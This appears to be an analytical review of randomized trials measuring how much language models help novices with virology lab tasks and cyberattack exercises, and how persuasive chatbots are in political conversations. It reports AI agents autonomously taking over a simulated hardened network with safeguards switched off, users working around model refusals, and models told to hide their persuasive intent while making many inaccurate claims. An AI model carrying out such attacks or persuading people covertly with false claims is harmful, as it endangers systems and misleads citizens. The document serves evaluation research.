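Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they expected novices to do well without help. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The gap between their two forecasts was only 10 points, compared with 15 in the whole sample, so they do not seem to have thought especially highly of the models. These comparisons are rough because there were only 17 virologists.

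If the overall forecasts of 12 and 27 percent had been right, the trial would have had slightly more than 75 percent power. It was therefore a fair test of what most respondents believed, and the result did not support them. The respondents had also estimated the chance of a major disease outbreak in 2028 caused by people, accidentally or deliberately. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small revision seems right, because the trial could exclude only a large effect.

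### Wrong advice from the models

The models in the trial were among the best then available, and were closely related to those that had helped novices answer far more biology questions correctly in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio. The trial paper mentions that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a collaboration between SecureBio and RAND, examines these errors in detail, using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

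They focused on a part of the cloning task that needed no manual skill. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A language model should be good at this, since it involves comparing sequences on a screen.

The original analysis made this step look more successful than it was. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested any materials, it counted 56 as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of them used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did.

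Poor choices before the physical work began therefore stopped more people than the original analysis had implied. If a better model had guided all 60 to a workable plan, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the cloning instead of 12. That estimate is a best case, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge, because people who made bad choices might also have made mistakes in the laboratory. The 29 who chose well were probably more careful than the rest.

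These numbers cover only the model arm, so they are better evidence of why people failed than of why the models gave no uplift. People without models also had to choose the right DNA, and slightly more of them completed the cloning. Wrong advice reduced uplift only if it misled people who would otherwise have found the answer, or if correct advice would have helped people who didn't get it. The latter seems likely, given how many people with models went wrong, but misleading people who would have succeeded alone would be more troubling for anyone who relies on a chatbot for legitimate work.

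The transcript analysis attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than to participants' lab work. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so problems with the lab work itself also explain many of the failures.

### Getting help out of a model

Participants might also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image. A photograph of unhealthy cells or an unfamiliar machine could have given a model information that a novice wouldn't know how to describe. The essay published by METR (2026), written by one of the trial's senior authors, adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that gives people a new model and a few hours of general training leaves little time for users to improve or for developers to improve the tools.

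The trial provides some evidence against this explanation. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more images. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle much. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The trial also didn't randomize how much participants used the models, and a person whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit from frequent use. The comparison covers only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. It therefore leaves out cloning, where detailed questions and complete sequences probably mattered most.

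The trial found no clear evidence that the models' effect on cell culture varied with participants' previous experience of biology, previous use of language models, or performance on a reasoning test. With 153 participants, the researchers could have detected only large differences.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without models became more confident that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less confident that theirs was helping. The model users had discovered limitations that the other group had no chance to encounter. Their loss of confidence did not simply reflect a worse experience, since both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

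### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge was the most popular explanation for the null result. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a would-be attacker can find published instructions fairly easily, and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid depends on the angle of the tool, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand, and students may need dozens of tries. If this kind of skill is the main barrier, improving written advice can help only to a limited extent.

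Several results from the trial fit this account. Both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. So many participants failed the warm-up at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on the second day. Most participants with a sound plan for cloning still could not complete the task.

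The pattern across the tasks fits the tacit-skill explanation less well. Keeping cells alive is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye when they are unhealthy. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet and no teacher, and models seemed to help most with this task. The models gave no visible advantage in cloning, which depended much more on choices a person could make at a computer. If tacit skill were the whole explanation, one would expect models to help more with cloning than with keeping cells alive.

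The results suggest that tacit skill is a real barrier, but one that novices can partly overcome, at least for some techniques. Participants acquired a fair amount of it in eight weeks through repetition and videos, and models may have sped this up by giving step-by-step instructions and helping them avoid failed attempts. The mid-2025 models performed poorly on a part of the work that required precision. This is weak evidence about later models, because the limitation was in the software rather than the laboratory.

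The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment, combine the tasks into a single project or hide what they were doing. The cloning was also simpler than much real cloning. The trial was harder in other respects, because an attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, study at night and ask other people for help. It isn't obvious which differences matter more, so neither arm's success rate is a direct estimate of how many novices could build a dangerous virus.

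### A repeat with newer models

The trial tested models available during one summer. Participants in the model arm gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so their tools changed during the study. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handle badly written prompts much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, and in November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future one. Active Site has said that it intends to repeat the study. METR's essay proposes running similar trials about twice a year, although the first took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run.

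Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of people with models to complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11 percent by 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since their earlier ones had been too high and they may have overcorrected. A repeat with the same number of participants would almost certainly detect a jump from 5 to 25 percent, but would have little chance of detecting the changes the forecasters predicted.

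## Lower-skilled people attempting cyberattack exercises: the RAND and UK AI Security Institute trial

Attackers do nearly all the work of a cyberattack at a computer, so volunteers can attempt a realistic one on practice systems. They don't need the manual skills that held back novices in the Active Site trial, and researchers can see whether an attack works instead of judging a written plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned RAND to run such an experiment to measure how much language models help non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the randomized controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

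### Three attack chains

The trial had 157 participants in skill tiers ranging from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI. All participants attempted "capture the flag" challenges, a common training exercise in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove they got in. RAND arranged the challenges into three attack chains, each a sequence of questions that followed an attack from start to end.

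Participants had eight hours and could use the models only as chatbots, which could give advice but not act on the target. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most differences between the two arms were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

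An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each arm, and 20 percent of novices would finish the easiest chain without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval around an observed 18-point gain would then run from about −2 to +38 points. Detecting a gain of that size with 80 percent power would take 96 novices per arm, or 192 in total, which is more people than the whole trial had.

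Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain among novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern found in other research where AI helps weaker performers most. The evidence that novices gained more is weaker than the evidence for the 18-point gain itself, because comparing the two groups combines the random error of two differences. If the technical group also had about 39 people per arm and half of them would finish unaided, the 13-point gap between the tiers has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the true gain could well be larger for technical participants than for novices. Technical participants may also have gained less because the task was easy and left them less room to improve.

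A hacking competition called NeuroGrid produced a similar pattern with far more people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers an analysis of 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 percent. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the ratios may partly reflect other differences between the teams that did and those that didn't.

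### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone gets the lowest possible result. If nobody completes a task in either arm, the measured uplift is zero, even if the model helped many people get most of the way. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* came close to a floor effect.

Even if every participant in the RAND trial had attempted a hard chain and nobody in the control arm had finished it, a standard two-sided test would have needed at least six finishers in the AI arm to show a significant difference. A model that raised the success rate from zero to 3 percent would produce only two or three successes in an arm of 78, so the trial would almost always miss the effect. Yet a 3 percent success rate could be a serious problem if thousands of people were trying.

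The results for the hard chains are therefore good evidence that chatbots in 2025 did not turn many lower-skilled people into capable attackers within eight hours, but weak evidence about smaller gains or about people with more time. Recruiting more participants would help only if some of them could finish, so scoring partial progress is usually better. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottlenecks, the steps where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

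### Getting started and carrying out the attack

Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could look at where in the attack AI helped. Among novices, uplift was strongest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack.

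A hypothetical chain of four questions shows how the two would look in the data. In the first case, AI raises the pass rate on the first question from 40 to 60 percent, but 70 percent of those who reach each later question pass it with or without AI. In the second case, AI raises the pass rate on every question from 70 to 80 percent of those who reach it.

| Gap between the arms in people who get past each question | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
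|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps only with starting | 20 points | 14 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| AI helps equally at every step | 10 points | 15 points | 17 points | 17 points |

When a model helps people start, the gap between the groups shrinks at later steps as people drop out for other reasons, whereas help with execution makes the gap grow with each step. RAND's finding resembles the first pattern, but a floor effect could also produce it. If the later questions were so hard that hardly anyone passed them, even doubling the pass rate would create no visible gap there, and all the measurable uplift would be at the beginning.

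Comparing only the people who reached a later question doesn't solve the problem. If AI helped weaker novices past the first question, the AI group at the second question would contain more weak novices than the control group, and AI would look less useful than it was. A cleaner test would randomly assign some participants to start partway through, with the earlier steps done for them. Amazon's graders did something similar with written plans, judging each stage as if the previous stages had succeeded.

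The trial was not blinded, so part of the gap on the first questions may also have come from novices without AI giving up because they knew others had help. This effect would not apply to a real attacker.

Onboarding uplift could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, while execution uplift makes each attempt more dangerous. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to keep patching known weaknesses and prepare for more persistent attackers.

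Records of actual misuse suggest the opposite. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic chose cases with enough detail to assess, so the accounts are not a random sample, and the analysis did not compare them with attackers who lacked AI. Both findings can be right if people who already know how to start an attack use AI mainly for the parts they find difficult.

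### Why the speed comparison is unreliable

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable as whole groups, but the people who finish in each arm may not be comparable, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose each arm has 100 novices, and 20 in each would finish in four hours with or without AI. Another 18 in the AI arm finish only because they have it. In this example, AI doesn't change the speed of anyone who could have finished without it.

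- If the extra 18 people take seven hours each, finishers in the AI arm average 5.4 hours, compared with four hours in the control arm. AI appears to slow people down.
- If the extra 18 take one hour each, because the model practically handed them the solution, finishers in the AI arm average 2.6 hours. AI appears to make people about 1.6 times as fast.

NeuroGrid may be an example of the first distortion. The AI teams solved more challenges than the human teams, but they were slightly slower on average among teams that solved at least one. Among elite teams, those with AI were several times faster. In the RAND trial, AI may have enabled slower participants to finish, in which case the 2.2 figure would understate the benefit to those who could have finished without it. The figure alone doesn't show whether this happened.

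The solution is to keep everyone in the analysis and compare the share of each arm that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on. People who never finish count as unfinished at the eight-hour limit. This measures speed and success together and keeps the randomized groups intact. It would show how many attackers succeed within a given time, which is what a defender cares about, but not how much faster AI made any particular person.

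### What half the AI users ran into

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient.

The trial estimated the effect of giving lower-skilled people chatbots that had their safeguards on and refused some requests. The underlying models might have helped more if they had answered everything. The Active Site trial removed the filters that block dangerous requests, so the two "uplift" results measure different quantities, even apart from the difference between biology and hacking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift study" as a main term partly because the phrase does not specify the estimand, the exact quantity an experiment sets out to estimate.

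Testing the safeguarded product is reasonable for measuring what an unskilled attacker could do with an ordinary subscription. It is less useful for judging what would happen if someone got around the safeguards or used a model whose developer had published its weights (the numbers that make up the model), so that anyone could run and modify it.

RAND could not estimate the effect the models would have without safeguards by excluding participants who received refusals. Participants probably received more refusals if they got further into an attack or asked more explicit questions, so the half who received none were not a random sample of the arm. Estimating the effect of the safeguards would require a third arm, randomly assigned to use the same models without them.

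### Agents that work without the participant

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and act on the results instead of only giving advice. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report that Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

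Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges. That is plausible, but RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so the test did not measure how novices would do with it. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress on the same target. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate the two effects.

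The test shows that the floor effect in the human trial revealed little about the danger. Although hardly anyone could finish the hard chains with a chatbot in 2025, software could finish them almost unaided by April 2026.

AISI's own tests then moved on to much harder targets. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it without human help. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took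 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

An experiment designed like RAND's would have missed this ability. RAND's participants could not hand the work to an agent, and the eight-hour limit would have ended a typical run by either model before it finished. The trial also counted how many people succeeded, which is a poor measure once one person can start several attacks at once. At the median cost, someone with $1,680 could run GPT-6.2 Astra against ten such networks, and if all ten attacks worked, that count would rise by only one.

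The control arm also becomes less informative. If novices never succeed alone and an agent always succeeds, uplift is 100 percentage points, and recruiting people to confirm it adds little. People could still differ in how well they do whatever the agent doesn't do for them. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. A real attacker would have to get a model to cooperate, find a way into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person do any of this.

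The first of those obstacles may not last long. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who expects models with published weights to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027. An estimate of uplift from a safeguarded chatbot would then apply to fewer of the people it was meant to cover.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, who can detect and respond to attacks. Defenders can also use AI, and a test without defenders leaves out that benefit. Researchers could randomly assign AI to the attacking side, the defending side, both or neither, and measure how often attacks succeed in each case. Such trials would be considerably more complex and expensive than capture-the-flag exercises, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

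## What makes AI conversation persuasive: the UK experiments with 77,000 responses

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of a model make it persuasive. It reports three pre-registered experiments run in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political stances. Short online conversations make large samples possible, and the experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

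The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated a stance, such as cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The rating combined three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then explained their view in writing and chatted with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the stance without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants could stop after two exchanges and had to stop after ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterward, participants rated the stance again.

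Most people in the control group chatted with a model about non-political topics, such as pets or working from home. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. An effect of 9 points means that average support rose from, say, 60 to 69, not that 9 percent of people changed sides.

### Many comparisons from one set of conversations

The experiments used a factorial design, which varies several things at once and randomizes each separately. A computer randomly chose the stance, the model, whether the model had extra training in persuasion, whether it received information about the participant, and which of eight persuasion strategies it followed. In two of the experiments, some participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

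Each conversation counts towards several comparisons. To estimate the effect of giving the model personal information, the researchers compared conversations with and without it. Both sets contained, on average, the same mix of models, strategies and stances, so those could not explain a difference. They could then regroup the same conversations by strategy, whereas separate experiments would have needed a new sample for each question.

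However, each estimate is an average over the mix of conditions the researchers chose. If a strategy works well for one model and badly for another, the average doesn't accurately describe its effect on either. The researchers checked for some of these interactions but could not test every combination, because they could not fine-tune models whose weights were unpublished.

Asking for opinions beforehand also made the experiments more sensitive, because a person's first rating predicts much of the second. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjustment for the first rating. Detecting a 2-point shift with 80 percent power then takes about 900 people per arm, instead of the 2,450 needed with a standard deviation of 25.

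| What the researchers changed | Added effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Choosing the best of 12 candidate replies, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, developers' own models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
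| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

The single messages moved opinions by 6.1 points (GPT-4o) and 6.9 points (GPT-4.5). They took about a minute to read and had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. A small experiment could easily miss the gap, since detecting a 3-point difference takes about 400 people per arm, even after adjusting for participants' first ratings.

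### Larger models and later training

Many people fear that models will become more persuasive as they grow, which would favour whoever can afford the largest. Random assignment can show how persuasive each model is, but not whether its size is the reason, because large and small models also differ in their data and later training. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by giving ten open models from two families, Qwen and Llama, the same further training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.83 points in persuasion, close to the 1.59 for all models.

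The gains seem to shrink towards the top of this range. The largest Llama model took about 47 times as much computation to train as a mid-sized Qwen model, but its effect was only 1.35 points larger, or about 0.8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. A curve fitted the ten models slightly better than a straight line, but the difference could be due to chance. Extending the straight line to much larger models may therefore overestimate their effect.

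Among models post-trained by their developers, those trained with more computation were not clearly more persuasive. The estimated gain was 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The most persuasive was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with an effect of 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which by outside estimates used several times as much computation, had effects of 10.5 and 9.1 points.

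In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version across all conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, the work a developer does after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. By their straight-line estimate, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The comparison is valid only if both versions had the same initial training, and outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed. If the initial training was the same, an update that OpenAI probably did not design for political persuasion had a larger effect than any of the researchers' training for persuasion.

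### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained the open models on about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment, selected because people's opinions had moved further by the end than their starting views and backgrounds predicted.

The second method left the chat model unchanged and added a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers built it from GPT-4o, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained the reward model to predict from the partial conversation how persuasive the full one would be. In a new conversation, the chat model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only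 the one the reward model scored highest.

| Effect on opinion (points) | First reply sent | Reward model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no fine-tuning | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama 405B, no fine-tuning | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| Llama 405B, fine-tuned | 7.81 | 9.93 |

This table illustrates the factorial design. For the large Llama model, the reward model added 2.12 points whether or not the researchers had also fine-tuned Llama. The two methods did not measurably interact, so a single estimate of each method's effect describes the results fairly well.

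Fine-tuning may have failed because of how its examples were chosen. How far an opinion moves depends heavily on the person, so the conversations with the biggest shifts include many ordinary ones with unusually persuadable people. The comparison also slightly favored models without fine-tuning, because only they received one of the eight strategies, which in that experiment averaged about half a point more than the basic instruction. Correcting for this might show a small benefit from fine-tuning, but one far smaller than the reward model's.

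The often-quoted figure that post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive is the best case, a rise of 3.04 points shown in the first row of the table. For the open models together, the reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, an increase of about a third. For the developers' own models, it added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, or about 6 percent.

Selection helps only if the candidate replies differ. If their predicted effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is a small gain when the standard deviation is small. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies' finished models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. In their experiments, all the candidates for a reply followed the same strategy, and they expect that selecting among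 replies written under different strategies would work better.

### Knowing the person

Another fear is microtargeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to find the argument most likely to sway each person. The researchers tested three versions. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and written explanation. The other two used this information, along with details such as age, education, party and ideology, in fine-tuning or in the reward model. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no version added more than a point.

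The interval excludes zero, so personal information probably helps a little. Half a point might matter to a campaign reaching millions of people, and only a very large experiment could have measured it. But the comparison probably understates how much models adapt to people, because participants in the "generic" conversations could reveal their concerns as they talked, and the model could respond to them. The experiments measured only the benefit of having survey-type data about someone in advance, and years of private messages might help more.

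### Facts, or the appearance of facts

The eight strategies came from research on how people persuade each other. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an average effect of 8.34 points. Telling it to focus on facts, evidence and new information produced 10.60. The difference of 2.26 points is the reported 27 percent improvement from prompting.

To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The results below come from the second conversation in the first experiment, in which GPT-4o discussed a wide range of issues.

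| Strategy | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 8.0 | +2.65 |
| Techniques from parliamentary debate | 3.9 | +1.11 |
| Free choice among the strategies | 3.4 | +0.86 |
| Storytelling | 2.2 | +0.75 |
| Showing that others agree | 3.3 | +0.21 |
| Basic instruction only | 1.6 | 0 |
| Appeals to the person's moral values | 1.0 | −0.25 |
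| Deep canvassing (listening first) | 0.9 | −0.68 |

Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims a strategy produced and its persuasiveness was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is uncertain. In a broader analysis of all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion, and 75 percent among developers' own models.

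Deep canvassing may have done poorly because the researchers told the model to draw out the person's views before offering any evidence, which leaves little time for argument in a nine-minute chat. People may also respond differently to a sympathetic human than to software, so the result does not show that listening is useless. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their results apply only to these strategies as language models carry them out.

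The researchers also did not randomize the number of claims. They randomized instructions, and an instruction to use evidence can make replies longer, more confident and more authoritative too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test with newer models. They limited some models to replies of about 50 words and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5).

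This is good evidence that the amount a model writes matters, but weaker evidence that facts in particular do, because short, slow replies contain less of everything. Participants' ratings give a little support to the role of facts. Under the limits, their scores for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their scores for enjoyment and feeling understood. Even if factual claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents.

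### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. Overall, 81 percent passed. The share was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions.

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78 percent of the time under the other strategies.
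- For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered the share from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third.
- The reward model lowered it by 2.2 points among the open models, while fine-tuning, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. But all of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the newer models. The overall level of accuracy also seems unstable. Between the second and third experiments, which used the same issues and were only weeks apart, the share of accurate claims rose from 70 to 81 percent for GPT-4.5 and from 80 to 89 percent for the older GPT-4o. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the same procedure in a later experiment,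 warns that scores can differ between studies because the information available online has changed. Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of this problem, and accuracy fell under the evidence instruction within both the second and the third.

A condition that produces more claims can easily produce both more true ones and more false ones, so lower accuracy in a more persuasive condition doesn't show that the models persuaded people by misleading them. Suppose a model makes 10 claims, 78 percent of them accurate, and then, when told to use more evidence, makes 25 claims, 62 percent of them accurate. The accurate claims rise from about 8 to 15 or 16, and the inaccurate ones from about 2 to 9 or 10. If the second conversation is more persuasive, the extra true claims could explain it just as well as the false ones. The errors may be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it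 can state reliably.

The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama model to make up information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary evidence instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points, so people in the two conditions read nearly the same amount of false information. A second analysis compared conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments, and in some they were less persuasive.

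False claims do not seem to explain why these models are persuasive, but they do not seem to make them much less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. Someone who optimized a model only for persuasion would therefore get little warning from the audience as its accuracy declined.

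The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, training, strategy and personal information. The actual effect of these conversations averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start, it averaged 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in a typical condition.

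### One month later

In the first experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions again after a month. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

| Effect on opinion (points) | Immediately | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 | 3.75 |
| 200-word message from GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

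It is impressive that a nine-minute chat still had an effect of 3 points a month later. But by then the advantage of conversation over a written message had fallen from almost 3 points to less than 0.2. Given the published standard errors, the difference after a month could plausibly be as large as 2 points in either direction, so conversation may have kept some of its lead. But the experiment gives no evidence that it did, and a campaign that wants to change opinions lastingly might do almost as well with cheap written messages.

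The decline appears to continue after the first month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants 5 to 10 months after conversations with newer models and found that an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Neither study measured the effect of talking to the same persuasive chatbot every week.

### Paid participants and the wish to please

Participants heard one side of an argument and then answered the same questions they had answered a few minutes earlier. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and changed their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing them with the control group doesn't remove this effect, because people who chatted about pets had no hint about which way to change their answers.

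Some of the effect lasted for months, which is evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, since they had little reason to keep repeating an opinion they never held. The part that faded is harder to interpret. It could have been real persuasion that people forgot, or politeness from people who never changed their minds.

Comparisons between two persuasive conditions are more trustworthy than the total effects. Participants in both conditions knew they were talking to a model that favoured one side, so much of any demand effect should cancel out. Some may remain, because a model that keeps producing statistics for one side makes its purpose more obvious, though that need not inflate its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. The UK researchers had told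 their models to hide that intention, so the total effects may be too high for settings where chatbots must disclose it.

Weighting the responses to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results. Dropout rates differed slightly between conditions but were at most a few percent in most of them, and the main findings held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion.

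The weights cannot correct for the fact that all participants had agreed to take part, had passed a short writing test and were being paid. Their pay did not depend on staying beyond two exchanges, so the average of seven suggests that they were interested once a conversation had begun. But the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* acknowledges that people outside a survey may be less willing to hold long political conversations.

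The stances may also have been easier to shift than the opinions that decide elections. Public support for the first ten was moderate, which left room for movement, and many of the others were policies that people rarely think about. A change in someone's rating also doesn't show that they would act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) examined that question separately in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

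The models tested are now old. In the 2026 experiments, newer models following the evidence strategy moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for the earlier evidence strategy. The issues and participants were different, so the increase is only a rough guide to how much models have improved.

### Which fears the results support

Very large models do not seem to gain a decisive advantage in persuasion from their size, and personal data adds little to what a model can do without it. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues described these findings as contrary to popular concerns, a phrase that the journal version left out. The findings do weaken those concerns, but the journal version's more careful wording is better because size and personal data both still increase persuasion. The developers of the largest models also control the post-training that made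 the biggest difference, so they could still have an advantage.

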